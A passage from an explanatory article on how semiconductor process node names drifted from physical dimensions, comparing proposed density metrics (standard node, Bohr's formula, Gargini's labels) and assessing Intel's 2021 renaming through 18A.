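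The revised processes did improve, so their new names were not pure relabeling. But each revision adds an extra point to a chart of names over time, and that point looks the same as one for a full generation.

### Labels in quotation marks

The ITRS stopped using the word "node" for its own targets in 2005, but readers still needed to know which targets went with which products. In 2013 the roadmap began printing the industry's "node name" in a separate row, in quotation marks, beside the half-pitch. Its calculations did not use the label. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* (2014), a paper on the models behind the 2013 edition, derives the density of logic and memory from the square of the first metal layer's half-pitch.

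The IRDS kept the quotation marks. Its 2020 edition lists these labels and pitches:

| Year | Industry label | Gate pitch (nm) | Metal pitch (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "5" | 48 | 36 |
| 2022 | "3" | 45 | 24 |
| 2025 | "2.1" | 42 | 20 |
| 2028 | "1.5" | 40 | 16 |
| 2031 | "1.0 eq" | 38 | 16 |
| 2034 | "0.7 eq" | 38 | 16 |

From "3" onward, each label is 0.7 times the previous one, rounded. Between 2028 and 2034, the label halves while the metal pitch stays at 16 nm and the gate pitch shrinks by 2 nm. The roadmap projected that further density gains would come from stacking layers of transistors, which would not show up in any length measured on the chip's surface.

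Under the roadmap's definition, the label for 2020 should be 18 (half of 36), and IEEE writes that the industry "misnamed" this generation "5 nm". The roadmap also projected that lines and gaps would stop shrinking at about 7 to 8 nm. EDACafe (2020) points out that a process with real 7 nm features would therefore arrive only around 2030, more than a decade after TSMC began selling "7 nm".

### The case for names as generation marks

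Chipmakers answered that their customers did not choose a process by its name. A foundry gives chip design companies its prices and a design kit, which contains the rules for laying out circuits and models of how the transistors behave. A company can use the kit to work out how large and fast its chip will be and how much power it will use, so the name only has to identify the generation. GlobalFoundries used "14 nm" because the process offered roughly a generation's improvement in speed and energy efficiency, and Kengeri said that as long as customers saw that value, "they don't care what the technology is called or what is inside."

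Philip Wong, then TSMC's vice president of corporate research, made the same point at the Hot Chips conference in August 2019. He said node numbers used to refer to features on the chip but had become like the names of car models, according to Cutress's live report, *Hot Chips 31 Keynote Day 2* (2019). DVHardware quotes his examples, a BMW 5-series and a Mazda 6, and his advice not to confuse a node's name with what the technology offers.

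The reaction to 14XM supports part of this defense. The foundries' customers knew before production began that their chips would not shrink, so the name did not mislead them. The reaction also shows that Kengeri was wrong about what they valued, because they wanted smaller chips as well as better transistors.

Investors, journalists and forecasters who don't have a design kit often have only the name to use when comparing companies. Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at VLSI Research, told Courtland that the names were "spin" meant to hide widening technological gaps between chipmakers. The names show the order of generations within one company, where "16 nm" followed "20 nm" and was better, but they don't work for comparing companies, as the "14 nm" processes of Intel and IBM show. WikiChip also judged Intel's long-delayed "10 nm" comparable to the foundries' "7 nm".

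The car comparison is also weak because BMW's 5 has no unit, and carmakers do not compete to build the first 5. The slides for the same talk, Wong (2019), in *IC Technology*, present TSMC's N7 process as the "World's first 7 nm", which makes sense only if 7 nm means the same thing at every company.

Wong did not want the names used to measure progress. The slides plot the density of several kinds of circuit since 1970 as evidence that Moore's law continues. A year later, in a conference abstract that McLellan (2020) quotes in *DAC 2020*, Wong called gate length "all but obsolete" as a yardstick and argued that the benefits of new chip technology come from density.

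## Proposals to replace the names with measurements, 2016 to 2020

In 2016 even specialists disagreed about which company had the best process. For *Silicon Lacks Clear Metrics*, Merritt (2016) asked three analysts about the coming "10 nm" generation. Linley Gwennap expected Intel to beat TSMC and Samsung, Dan Hutcheson thought TSMC was moving faster than Intel, and Handel Jones predicted that the two would be roughly tied. Between 2015 and 2020, engineers proposed four ways to settle such questions by measurement.

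### The standard node

ASML's engineers kept names in nanometers but calculated them from two lengths. In a 2015 conference paper they plotted the names of many processes against half the gate pitch times half the metal pitch, and fitted a curve to the points. McLellan (2017), in *The ASML Standard Node*, gives their formula:

standard node = 0.14 × (half gate pitch × half metal pitch)^0.67

Scotten Jones, president of the consulting firm IC Knowledge, suspected that as many as 14 of ASML's 51 points were projections for processes that did not exist yet. Jones (2016), in *The 2017 Leading Edge Semiconductor Landscape*, repeated the exercise with 55 processes from 12 companies, only two of them projected, and used whole pitches:

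standard node = 0.0427 × (gate pitch × metal pitch)^0.6929

Intel's "14 nm" process has pitches of 70 and 52 nm, so its standard node is 0.0427 × (70 × 52)^0.6929, or 12.5 nm. Samsung's "14 nm" process, with pitches of 78 and 64 nm, has a standard node of 15.6 nm. TSMC's "20 nm" and "16 nm" processes both have a standard node of 17.2 nm because their pitches are the same.

The result is still not a length on the chip. Jones fitted the formula to the industry's names, so it reproduces their average exaggeration. If the names had been lengths, the exponent would have been about 0.5, since a length varies with the square root of an area. With an exponent of 0.6929, a company can reach a standard node 0.7 times the previous one by multiplying density by 1.67, whereas shrinking the actual lengths to 0.7 times their previous size would multiply density by 2.04. The formula puts every company on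 one scale, so readers can use it to rank companies but not to measure how fast chips are shrinking.

McLellan guessed that ASML had chosen its constants to match Intel's names, which were less aggressive than the foundries'. ASML's formula fits this guess, giving 21.2 nm for Intel's "22 nm" process and 13.4 nm for its "14 nm" process, both within 5 percent of the name. For TSMC's "20 nm" and "16 nm" processes, it gives 18.3 nm in both cases.

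The main weakness of the standard node is that two pitches do not determine the size of a circuit. Designers assemble logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that sit in rows of equal height. Engineers count that height in tracks, the number of wires that fit across the cell:

cell height = number of tracks × metal pitch

As the pitches became harder to shrink, companies reduced the number of tracks. TSMC went from 7.5 tracks at "10 nm" to 6 at "7 nm", which made cells 20 percent shorter before any change in pitch. A shorter cell has room for fewer fins, so each transistor carries less current unless the company compensates, for example with taller fins. A 9-track cell typically has four fins per transistor and a 7.5-track cell has three (Jones, 2017, *Intel Manufacturing Day*).

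In July 2017 Jones added tracks to the formula, which changed the ranking. Calculated from pitches alone, the standard node of Intel's "10 nm" process was 8.0 nm, as low as any foundry's "7 nm". With tracks included, Intel's figure rose to 8.3 nm, above TSMC's "7 nm" at 7.9 and GlobalFoundries' at 7.8. These gaps are small, and Jones warned that the new formula still left out secondary effects on density.

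### Bohr's density measure

In March 2017 Mark Bohr of Intel proposed that every company publish its transistor density with each process name. Bohr, in *Let’s clear up the node naming mess*, rejected the product of the two pitches because it ignores cell design. He also rejected dividing a finished chip's transistor count by its area, since the answer depends heavily on how much memory the designer included and how fast the chip had to run. Instead he revived an older formula based on two common cells:

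density = 0.6 × (transistors in NAND cell / its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in flip-flop cell / its area)

The NAND cell is a four-transistor circuit that outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. The flip-flop cell stores one bit and includes extra circuitry for testing the chip. Jones (2018), in *Leading Edge Logic Comparison*, counts 36 transistors in it.

Intel's "10 nm" process has a gate pitch of 54 nm and a cell height of 272 nm. Using Jones's cell widths of 3 gate pitches for the NAND cell and 19 for the flip-flop, the calculation is:

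NAND cell: 4 / (3 × 54 nm × 272 nm) = 90.8 MTr/mm²

Flip-flop cell: 36 / (19 × 54 nm × 272 nm) = 129.0 MTr/mm²

Density: 0.6 × 90.8 + 0.4 × 129.0 = 106.1 MTr/mm²

Intel reported 100.8, about 5 percent less, probably because its own flip-flop differs from the one Jones assumed.

The same example shows that density can rise without a change in either pitch. Chipmakers separate neighboring cells with inactive "dummy" gates, and Intel had just gone from two at each boundary to one. With two, each cell would be one gate pitch wider and the density would be 89.9 MTr/mm². Removing one dummy gate therefore raises density by 18 percent, close to the roughly 20 percent Intel claimed.

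The formula averages densities, so the weights act as shares of chip area, although Bohr explained them as the ratio of very small to very large cells in typical designs. If 60 percent of the cells were NANDs, the much larger flip-flops would fill most of the area, and the density in this example would be 121.7 MTr/mm² instead of 106.1.

Bohr wanted companies to report the size of their SRAM cells separately, because the amount of SRAM varies so much between chips. Intel's smallest "10 nm" SRAM cell fits six transistors into 0.0312 µm², or 192 MTr/mm², nearly twice the density of its logic, so adding memory to a chip would raise its average density with no improvement in the process. WikiChip notes that the formula also leaves out analog circuits and the empty space designers need around hot or fast parts, so real chips are less dense than the calculated figure.

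The proposal suited Intel. *Intel Unveils 10, 22nm Processes* (Merritt, 2017) reports that Intel challenged its rivals to adopt the measure while announcing its own "10 nm" figure, and estimated that TSMC's and Samsung's "10 nm" processes were about half as dense as its own. An outside estimate by SemiWiki made Intel's process about 1.7 times as dense as the next best "10 nm" process, though Intel's was not yet in production.

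Merritt (2017), in *Foundries Need Clear Benchmarks*, called the measure "somewhat self-serving" and reported that rival foundries had not responded, perhaps to avoid admitting that Intel was ahead. According to Silicon Semiconductor, Bohr believed the foundries had once used a similar measure and dropped it when their progress slowed.

Intel's self-interest does not make its density formula wrong, and Intel could not expect to lead by that measure for long. SemiWiki estimated that, by the same formula, TSMC's "7 nm" process would be 1.13 times as dense as Intel's "10 nm" process.

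Jones thought the measure technically good but doubted that analysts could get the data in time. Companies usually disclose the two pitches when they first describe a process, but the details of the cells may stay unknown until someone can cut open a finished chip. Jones suggested to Intel that a neutral organization such as the IEEE make the measure a standard, so that every company would use it.

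In 2018 Jones converted Bohr's densities back into nanometers by fitting them to the names:

standard node = 183.95 × density^(−0.706)

Intel's reported density of 100.8 million transistors per square millimeter gives 7.1 nm for its "10 nm" process. Earlier calculations gave 8.0 nm using only the pitches and 8.3 nm when the number of tracks was included.

### Gargini's three lengths and tiers

Paolo Gargini, the IRDS chairman, wanted to return to lengths that anyone could measure. In April 2020 he proposed a label that combined the gate pitch (G), the metal pitch (M) and the number of layers of transistors, called tiers (T). The "5 nm" generation, with a gate pitch of 48 nm, a metal pitch of 36 nm and one tier, would be labeled G48M36T1.

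The label has no formula for density, but the product of the pitches approximates the smallest area for a transistor, which gives:

relative density = T / (G × M)

G48M36T1 means one transistor per 1,728 nm². The roadmap's entry for 2034 is G38M16T4, or four transistors per 608 nm², which is 11.4 times as dense. Over the same period, the industry's label goes from "5" to "0.7 eq". If those labels were lengths, density would increase 51 times.

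Gargini included the tiers because he expected printing machines to reach their limit around 2029, after which only stacking transistors could raise density. A second layer could nearly double density.

*A Better Way to Measure Progress in Semiconductors*, the online version of Samuel K. Moore's IEEE Spectrum article, quotes Gargini as saying, "These three parameters are all you need to know to assess transistor density." Bohr's criticism of the pitch product applies to these parameters too. Intel's "10 nm" process would be G54M36T1 and TSMC's "7 nm" process would be G54M40T1, based on the dimensions SemiWiki used in 2017, some of which were estimates. These labels make Intel's process look 11 percent denser. But TSMC's cells were 240 nm high and Intel's 272 nm, so a TSMC cell of the same width took up 12 percent less area. Replacing metal pitch with cell height would correct this comparison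 but still leave out the effect of the dummy gates.

### Logic, memory and the connections between them

Researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and TSMC had a different concern about the names. They worried that a countdown toward "1 nm", about the width of five silicon atoms, was convincing students that the field had no future. Philip Wong, who had compared process names to car models in 2019, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology* that the number of students had dwindled "at exactly the time we really need them."

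The group first met in June 2019 and included Chenming Hu, Tsu-Jae King Liu and Jeffrey Bokor, the Berkeley engineers credited with the FinFET. They wanted numbers that would rise with progress and have no natural endpoint. Their paper, *A Density Metric for Semiconductor Technology* (Wong et al., 2020), describes a whole computing system by three densities per square millimeter:

[logic transistors, main memory cells, connections between logic and main memory]

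If a system has several layers of transistors or stacked chips, the count for each square millimeter includes everything stacked above it. Connections are included because moving data between processor and memory takes time and energy, and already limits many systems.

The group's example of a system with the best technology of each kind is [260M, 200M, 12K], where M stands for million and K for thousand. At 200 million memory cells per square millimeter, each cell has 5,000 nm² of space. With 12,000 connections per square millimeter, neighboring connections on a square grid would be about 9 µm apart.

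The group argued that computers need all three densities to grow together. Its historical data showed such balanced growth in systems from mobile processors to supercomputers. Connection density, however, had increased in jumps, whenever a new way of packaging chips arrived.

An engineer could not use the triple to name a manufacturing process. In the example, the memory figure comes from Samsung and the connection figure from TSMC, so no single process matches all three numbers.

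The values also depend on what one counts. In April 2020 IEEE Spectrum reported the paper's figures for leading technology as [38M, 383M, 12K]. The magazine's August article gave [260M, 200M, 12K], with nearly seven times the logic density and about half the memory density. The group had not specified how to measure logic density, and different methods can give very different results. TSMC's "5 nm" process, for example, reaches 286 million transistors per square millimeter in SRAM, but ordinary logic is much less dense. The choice of method for logic does not explain the difference in the memory figures.

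Michael Mayberry, Intel's chief technology officer, liked the idea of measuring the whole system but wanted tighter definitions. He suggested that the memory figure might have to cover only memory in the same package as the processor. He also pointed out that future computers might have several kinds of memory between the processor and long-term storage, so it would be less clear which was the "main" memory. The categories were already hard to apply to some systems. Cerebras, which makes very large chips for machine learning, used only SRAM placed beside the logic on the same piece of silicon.

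### Objections from designers and manufacturers

Brian Cline of Arm doubted that any single figure for logic density could suit every kind of chip, because ordinary processors, graphics processors and neural network processors contain different proportions of logic and SRAM. Using Intel's "10 nm" figures, the average density would be about 119 MTr/mm² if SRAM cells filled a fifth of a chip and logic the rest, and about 147 MTr/mm² if each filled half. The actual difference would be smaller because real memory blocks need extra circuitry.

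Arm had given up trying to find a single measure and was instead extracting the density of individual blocks from complete processor designs. Several experts suggested measuring one agreed design, such as an Arm processor, on every process. Jones considered this the true comparison, but in 2017 knew of no published data for it.

Kevin Gillespie, a senior fellow at AMD, said the company used something similar to Bohr's measure internally, but that customers also cared about "performance, power, and cost". Density is not enough because a denser process can be slower. SemiWiki reported that the first two versions of Intel's "10 nm" process would be slower than its improved "14 nm" process, called 14++, despite being much denser and using less power. A company that needed the fastest transistors might reasonably choose the older generation.

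Mayberry agreed that each chip design trades these qualities against one another, so "there is no single number that can ever capture how good a node is". But he thought an imperfect measure that everyone agreed on would be more useful than the names. Gurtej Singh Sandhu of Micron said that cost per bit was still the most important figure for memory.

Gregg Bartlett of GlobalFoundries questioned whether the industry needed a new measure. His company had given up on its "7 nm" process in 2018, and he said that few manufacturers and customers still depended on shrinking transistors. He thought it was more important to combine logic with specialized technologies such as radio. His argument holds for most chip companies, but Intel, Samsung and TSMC were still competing on the smallest transistors and earned a large share of the industry's manufacturing revenue.

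### Why the names survived

No organization could make chipmakers adopt a measure. ITRS had already asked companies to define what they meant by a node, with little success, and its successor had no more authority. The engineers also disagreed on a replacement. Jones had suggested that the IEEE standardize Bohr's measure, but three years later the chairman of the IEEE's roadmap proposed a different one.

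A company could also see in advance how it would rank. The table compares two processes using dimensions and estimates from 2016 and 2017. The second row uses Jones's original formula.

| Measure | Intel "10 nm" | TSMC "7 nm" | Which looks denser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name read as a length | 10 | 7 | TSMC |
| Standard node from pitches | 8.1 nm | 8.7 nm | Intel |
| Standard node with tracks | 8.3 nm | 7.9 nm | TSMC |
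| Bohr's density measure, relative to Intel | 1.00 | 1.13 | TSMC |
| Gargini's label | G54M36T1 | G54M40T1 | Intel |

If TSMC had replaced its name with Gargini's label, a process that customers knew as a generation ahead of Intel's "10 nm" would have appeared slightly behind it. Intel had the most to gain from a common measure, since all the proposed measures put its "10 nm" process much closer to TSMC's "7 nm" than the names did. But it would have gained little by adopting one alone, because buyers and investors would have had no equivalent figures from its rivals. Intel changed its process names in 2021 but did not use Bohr's densities. As Intel explains them, the names still use numbers that fall with each generation.

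## Intel's relabeling of 2021 and what followed

*Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (Shilov, 2018) reports that Intel started production of a new process every two years from 1999 to 2011. Its "14 nm" process followed three years later, in 2014, and "10 nm" did not reach volume production until 2019. By then the foundries were selling "7 nm", and Intel's names made the company look further behind than it was.

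### The "10 nm" delay

Intel first planned to ship "10 nm" processors in the second half of 2016. It moved volume production to 2017, then to 2018, and in April 2018 to 2019. Fortune (2018) puts the original target in 2015.

Much of the delay came from how large an increase in density Intel attempted. Intel set its goals for the process in early 2014 and aimed for 2.7 times the density of "14 nm", Murthy Renduchintala, a senior Intel executive, said in an interview that MacSurfer reposted. If the names "14 nm" and "10 nm" were physical sizes, the increase would be only 1.96 times. Renduchintala told analysts in 2018 that the aggressive target had caused the process's problems with yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, CDRinfo reported.

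Intel was still printing with 193 nm light, and double patterning was no longer enough. Some features needed four, five or six exposures, which lowered the yield. At the same time, Intel switched its finest wires from copper to cobalt and moved the gate's electrical contact from beside the transistor to directly above it. The new position saved about 10 percent of the area, but AnandTech's *Intel’s 10nm Cannon Lake Silicon Design* mentions reports that it was less reliable than Intel had expected. According to SemiWiki, Intel vice president Ben Sell told journalists in 2022 that the company had tried to do too much at once.

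The few "10 nm" chips that Intel sold in 2018 did reach the planned density. TechInsights' *Intel 10nm Logic Process Analysis* (2018) reported 100.8 MTr/mm² for a processor from a Lenovo laptop, 2.7 times the density of "14 nm". That multiple is based on the 37.5 MTr/mm² that Intel gave for "14 nm" in 2017. Intel's 2018 figure of 44.67 reduces the gain to 2.26 times, which is still more than the names imply.

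While "10 nm" was late, Intel kept improving "14 nm" and marked the revisions with plus signs. "14++++" became an industry joke, as Cutress (2021) recalls in *Intel's Process Roadmap to 2025*.

Intel's "7 nm" process was then delayed as well. In July 2020 the company announced that yield was about twelve months behind target and that the first products would come about six months later than planned (Intel, 2020). CEO Bob Swan expected them in late 2022 or early 2023, according to IPS News' *Intel’s 7nm products delayed*.

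### Intel's "10 nm" against the foundries' "7 nm"

Cutress lists the highest logic density of each company's processes, mostly using figures from WikiChip. The table gives the densities in millions of transistors per square millimeter (MTr/mm²).

| Name | Intel | Samsung | TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "10 nm" | 100.8 | 51.8 | 52.5 |
| "7 nm" | Not yet in production | 95.1 | 91.2 |

Intel's "10 nm" was nearly twice as dense as the other two processes with that name. It was also 6 percent denser than Samsung's "7 nm" and 10 percent denser than TSMC's. If the names had been lengths, the "7 nm" processes would have been about twice as dense as Intel's.

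SemiWiki's estimate of 2017 had put TSMC's "7 nm" ahead. TSMC's cells were indeed shorter than Intel's, at 240 nm, but they were also wider. Their gate pitch was 57 nm against Intel's 54 nm, and TSMC still put two dummy gates between neighboring cells where Intel put one. The trade site Angstronomics applies Bohr's density formula to these dimensions and counts 32 transistors in the flip-flop, fewer than Jones did. For TSMC's "7 nm", the calculation is:

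NAND cell: 4 / (4 × 57 nm × 240 nm) = 73.1 MTr/mm²

Flip-flop cell: 32 / (20 × 57 nm × 240 nm) = 117.0 MTr/mm²

Density: 0.6 × 73.1 + 0.4 × 117.0 = 90.6 MTr/mm²

The same method gives 100.3 for Intel's "10 nm".

These figures are for the smallest cells. In the taller cells that designers use for fast circuits, the two companies' densities were almost equal. WikiChip's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm* puts TSMC's fast cells at about 65 MTr/mm² and Intel's tallest cells about 1 percent higher.

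Intel was still behind, because by 2021 TSMC was shipping "5 nm" chips in volume. Published tables listed that process at 171 MTr/mm², a figure obtained by multiplying the density of "7 nm" by TSMC's advertised gain. Angstronomics instead measured the cells in an Apple processor and calculated 137.6. TSMC's best process was therefore about 1.4 times as dense as Intel's, a lead of one generation, while the names "10 nm" and "5 nm" imply a factor of four and a lead of two generations.

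### The announcement of July 26, 2021

Intel's new CEO, Pat Gelsinger, presented a plan to regain the lead by 2025. It covered five processes, all with new names. The gains and dates below come from Intel (2021), and the old names from Cutress.

| Old name | New name | Promised gain in performance per watt | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nm Enhanced SuperFin | Intel 7 | 10 to 15 percent | Products in 2021 |
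| 7 nm | Intel 4 | About 20 percent | Ready in second half of 2022 |
| 7+ | Intel 3 | About 18 percent | Ready in second half of 2023 |
| 5 nm | Intel 20A | No figure | 2024 |
| 5+ | Intel 18A | No figure | Early 2025 |

Each percentage compares a process with the one before it. Intel 7's percentage is its gain over "10 nm SuperFin", which was already on sale and kept its old name.

The "A" stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometer, so 20A suggests 2 nm and 18A suggests 1.8 nm. Intel planned to introduce two large changes with 20A. In its new transistor, RibbonFET, the gate surrounds the channel on all four sides instead of three. PowerVia moves the power wires to the back of the wafer, where they no longer take up space needed for signal wires.

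Intel 7 was already in volume production when Intel announced the new names, and only its name changed. TechInsights counts it as the fourth version of "10 nm". The other four processes were still in development.

Intel said that node names had not matched gate length since 1997 and that the new names would give customers "a more accurate view of process nodes across the industry". It had just started a foundry business, so outside customers would now compare its processes with TSMC's. According to WikiChip's *Intel 2021 Process Technology Update* (2021), Ann Kelleher, who ran Intel's process development, argued that Intel 7's gain of 10 to 15 percent was as large as a full generation's and justified a new number.

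Kelleher's argument relied on a different measure of progress from the one Intel had used for "14 nm" and "10 nm." The timeline in Futurum Research's *How Intel 18A-P Transistor Breakthroughs Shape CPU Design for Diamond Rapids* (2026) lists the gains Intel advertised for each process: 2.2 times the density for "14 nm," 2.7 times for "10 nm," and only performance-per-watt gains from Intel 7 onward. The 2021 announcement mentions "area improvements" for Intel 4 and Intel 3 but gives no figure. Intel had changed what a lower number meant, as well as relabeling its existing processes.

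### Names that compare companies

Cutress had been urging Intel to make the change and defended it. The foundries gave new numbers to small improvements, while Intel saved them for large ones. Samsung's "7 nm", "6 nm", "5 nm" and one of its "4 nm" processes were all versions of the same design. Cutress argues that the long wait for "10 nm" would have hurt Intel's reputation less if the company had called the first two revisions of its "14 nm" process "13 nm" and "12 nm".

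One Intel executive had defended the old names to Cutress much as the foundries defended theirs, saying that the customers who cared already knew the difference. Cutress replied that enthusiasts and financial analysts often did not know it.

Later measurements support "Intel 4" as a label for comparing companies. A cell's height multiplied by its gate pitch gives the area it needs per gate. For each process's fast cells, SemiWiki calculated 15,606 nm² for TSMC's "5 nm", 12,000 nm² for Intel 4 and an estimated 11,340 nm² for TSMC's "3 nm". Intel 4 falls between the two TSMC processes, which matches its name. TechInsights also judged the label appropriate in *Correctly Understanding the Intel 4 Scaling Value*.

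The result depends on comparing fast cells. Intel 4 had no small, dense cells, because Intel designed it for the computing part of its own processors. Angstronomics calculated its density at 122.8 MTr/mm², which is lower than that of the densest cells in TSMC's older "5 nm" process.

### Names that hide the history of one company

The new names are much less useful for following Intel over time. When TechInsights examined an Intel 7 processor in January 2022, it found that the logic used only tall cells, which were 408 nm high with a relaxed gate pitch of 60 nm. SemiWiki estimates their density at about 65 million transistors per mm², compared with about 100 million for the densest cells of the earlier "10 nm" versions. The logic was about a third less dense than Intel had advertised for "10 nm", even though the change from 10 to 7 implies that density doubled.

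Intel had a good reason to use the tall cells, since its processors needed speed more than density, and designers could still use the small cells. The density of 65 also matches TSMC's fast "7 nm" cells. "Intel 7" was therefore a fair name for comparing Intel with TSMC, but a chart that places it after "10 nm" shows a shrink that did not happen.

The relaxed cells also made Intel 4's density gain look larger. Intel advertised Intel 4 as twice as dense as Intel 7. WikiChip's *A Look At Intel 4 Process Technology* gives 2.04 times using the relaxed 60 nm gate pitch and 1.83 times using the original 54 nm. Intel 4's cells were only 1.22 times as dense as the densest "10 nm" cells.

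The new names also made Intel's delays harder to see. Under the old names, Intel would have launched "7 nm" processors in 2023, after TSMC had begun volume production of "3 nm". Instead it launched the process as Intel 4, which was just as late but reduced the gap between the numbers from four to one. ServeTheHome's *Intel Accelerated Manufacturing Node Names Changing* (2021) describes the rivals' smaller numbers as one of the main motives, because "10 nm" looked bad next to "5 nm" in an industry where smaller had meant better for decades. WikiChip doubted that Intel needed to rename anything.

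TechPowerUp's *Intel Rebadges 10nm Enhanced SuperFin Node as "Intel 7"* (2021) compared the new names to the "performance rating" of the 1990s. AMD and Cyrix processors of that time could not reach Intel's clock speeds but were somewhat competitive in practice. The two companies gave each processor a number meant to match the clock speed of an equally fast Intel processor. A "PR400" was supposed to rival a 400 MHz Pentium II, but TechPowerUp says it mostly did not.

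In both cases a company adopted its competitor's scale because its own numbers looked worse. But 400 MHz was a real clock speed, and a buyer could test the claim by running the same program on both processors. "Intel 7" is modeled on TSMC's "7 nm", which is only a label. Anyone testing the match must first decide whether to compare dense cells, fast cells, speed or power.

Intel left "nm" out of the new names, but journalists still added it. Cutress's article on the announcement already refers to "Intel 7nm products", and Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* (2025) describes 18A as "1.8nm-class".

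### Five nodes in four years

Intel promoted the plan as "five nodes in four years". RCR Wireless' *Research note* lists the five as Intel 7, Intel 4, Intel 3, 20A and 18A. Under the old naming, only two of them had new numbers, 7 and 5, and the other three counted as revisions, so Intel would have had to advertise the same plan as two nodes in four years.

The promise also didn't define when a node counted as complete. Cutress noted that Intel described some processes as "ready" and others as "ramping", and that neither term meant a customer could buy a chip. Before the event, ServeTheHome asked whether Intel was committing to mass production, since Intel had "launched" its "10 nm" process long before most of its products used it. Intel answered only that it would meet the needs of its business units.

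Intel 7 processors went on sale in 2021. Meteor Lake, the first processor with parts made on Intel 4, followed in December 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's roadmaps examined*. Intel had announced 2023 as the target, although WikiChip had reported a target of the first half of that year. Intel 3 reached volume production in mid-2024, at least half a year late.

Intel 20A never reached the market, although in 2023 Intel had shown a wafer of Arrow Lake processors made on it (Tom's Hardware, *Intel announces cancellation of 20A process node for Arrow Lake*). On September 4, 2024, Sell's *Continued Momentum for Intel 18A* announced that outside companies would make most of Arrow Lake and that Intel's engineers would move to 18A. Sell attributed the decision to early success with 18A, which already had fewer than 0.40 defects per square centimeter. Intel also wanted to save money, about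 $500 million according to TweakTown's *Intel cancels its 20A process node for Arrow Lake*.

The work on 20A was still useful after Intel dropped it, because 18A uses the same new transistor and backside power wiring. But the plan had listed the two separately, and in the announcement Sell still described the company as close to completing all five nodes.

Intel had planned 18A for early 2025. In October 2025 it was about to increase production to high volume, with the first Panther Lake processors due by the end of the year and widely available in January 2026, according to AZ Big Media. Output had reached up to 15,000 wafers a month by July 2026, according to *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026). In November the yield was 70 percent, according to *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026).

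Intel had given outside customers as a reason for the new names, but those customers took longer to arrive. In its 2021 announcement, Intel named Qualcomm as a partner for 20A, a process it later dropped. In November 2026, Lip-Bu Tan, Gelsinger's successor, announced the first outside customer for 18A but did not name it. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the customer chose a revised version called 18A-P.

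18A-P shows that Intel still had no fixed rule for when a process gets a new number. *Intel's performance-enhanced 18A-P process enters risk production* (Roach, 2026) reports that 18A-P is 9 percent faster than 18A at the same power. Intel had renamed "10 nm" to Intel 7 for a gain of 10 to 15 percent in performance per watt, but it marked this gain only by adding a letter.

### The density of 18A

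Published transistor density figures for 18A differ. Before the launch, TechInsights projected 238 MTr/mm², according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*. TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025) gives 184.21 MTr/mm².

The dimensions Intel has published support the lower figure. For a process with one dummy gate between cells, Angstronomics' version of Bohr's formula becomes:

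density = (0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19) / (gate pitch × cell height)

The table applies the formula to the densest cells of each process, using dimensions from Tom's Hardware and AnandTech. The densest 18A cells have a gate pitch of 50 nm and a height of 160 nm, so the formula gives 184.21 million transistors per square millimeter. At the same gate pitch, a density of 238 million would require cells 124 nm high.

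| Process | Gate pitch (nm) | Pitch of lowest wiring layer (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10 nm" | 54 | 40 | 272 | 100.3 |
| Intel 4 | 50 | 30 | 240 | 122.8 |
| Intel 3 | 50 | 30 | 210 | 140.4 |
| Intel 18A | 50 | 32 | 160 | 184.2 |

From Intel 4 to 18A, the number in the name fell by more than half, if 18A means 1.8 nm. The gate pitch stayed at 50 nm, and the pitch of the lowest wires rose from 30 to 32 nm. Gargini's proposed label would go from G50M30T1 to G50M32T1, which looks like a 6 percent loss of density. Density rose only because the cells became shorter, which was achieved partly by moving the power wires to the back of the wafer.

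Intel 4 and Intel 3 have fast cells of the same size, 240 nm high with a 50 nm gate pitch. Intel 3 is denser only because it added a set of smaller cells. If the names were physical lengths, Intel 3 would be 1.78 times as dense as Intel 4.

The formula gives 18A 1.31 times the density of Intel 3, which slightly understates the improvement in a finished circuit. A block of an Arm processor that Intel built on 18A took up about 28 percent less area than on Intel 3, equivalent to 1.39 times the density. Moving the power wires out of the way lets designers fill more of the chip with cells, which Intel credits with an 8 to 10 percent gain.

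### Three scores for the same promise

If the four years began with the announcement, they ended in July 2025. The density score below compares the densest cells of "10 nm" with those of 18A.

| What to count | Promised or implied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Names announced | 5 | 5 |
| Processes in volume production | 5 | 3 by July 2025, 4 by the end of 2025 |
| Doublings of density | 4.9, if the names were lengths | 0.9 |

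The plan was a complete success if we count names, but Intel had all the names on the first day. Counting processes in production is stricter but still generous, because it includes Intel 7, which was already in production when the four years began. Intel put three more processes into volume production, the last a few months after the deadline.

If the names were physical sizes, going from 10 to 1.8 would multiply transistor density by (10/1.8)², or 31, which is almost exactly five doublings for five nodes. The formula gives an increase of 184.2/100.3, or 1.84 times, which is 0.9 of a doubling. At the Moore's law rate of one doubling every two years, density would have doubled twice.

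Fast cells improved more, with the area per gate falling from 24,480 nm² in Intel 7 products to 9,000 nm² in 18A. Density therefore rose by a factor of 2.7, or 1.4 doublings, though part of that gain comes from starting with Intel 7's unusually large cells. Memory density rose less, by a factor of 1.49, or 0.6 of a doubling, as the smallest SRAM cell shrank from 0.0312 µm² in "10 nm" to 0.021 µm² in 18A.

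Intel told Cutress that it would measure its return to leadership by performance per watt, and it never promised five doublings. Intel's figures for the gains from Intel 7, Intel 4, Intel 3 and 18A, as listed by Futurum Research, multiply to a total of 1.8 to 1.9 times, or slightly less than one doubling over the five nodes.

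## Names below 3 nanometers, 2022 to 2026

After "2 nm", repeatedly multiplying by 0.7 gives about 1.4, 1.0 and 0.7, and chipmakers have switched to angstroms to avoid the decimals. Intel began with 20A and 18A. TSMC followed with A16, A14, A13 and A12, which stand for 1.6 down to 1.2 nm. imec uses the same form in its roadmaps.

The angstrom also lets the industry reuse its old numbers. Process names have already used 14, 10, 7, 5, 3 and 2 in nanometers, and imec's latest roadmap repeats all six in angstroms. If the names were lengths, A14 would be 100 times as dense as "14 nm".

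### Samsung's second "3 nm" version

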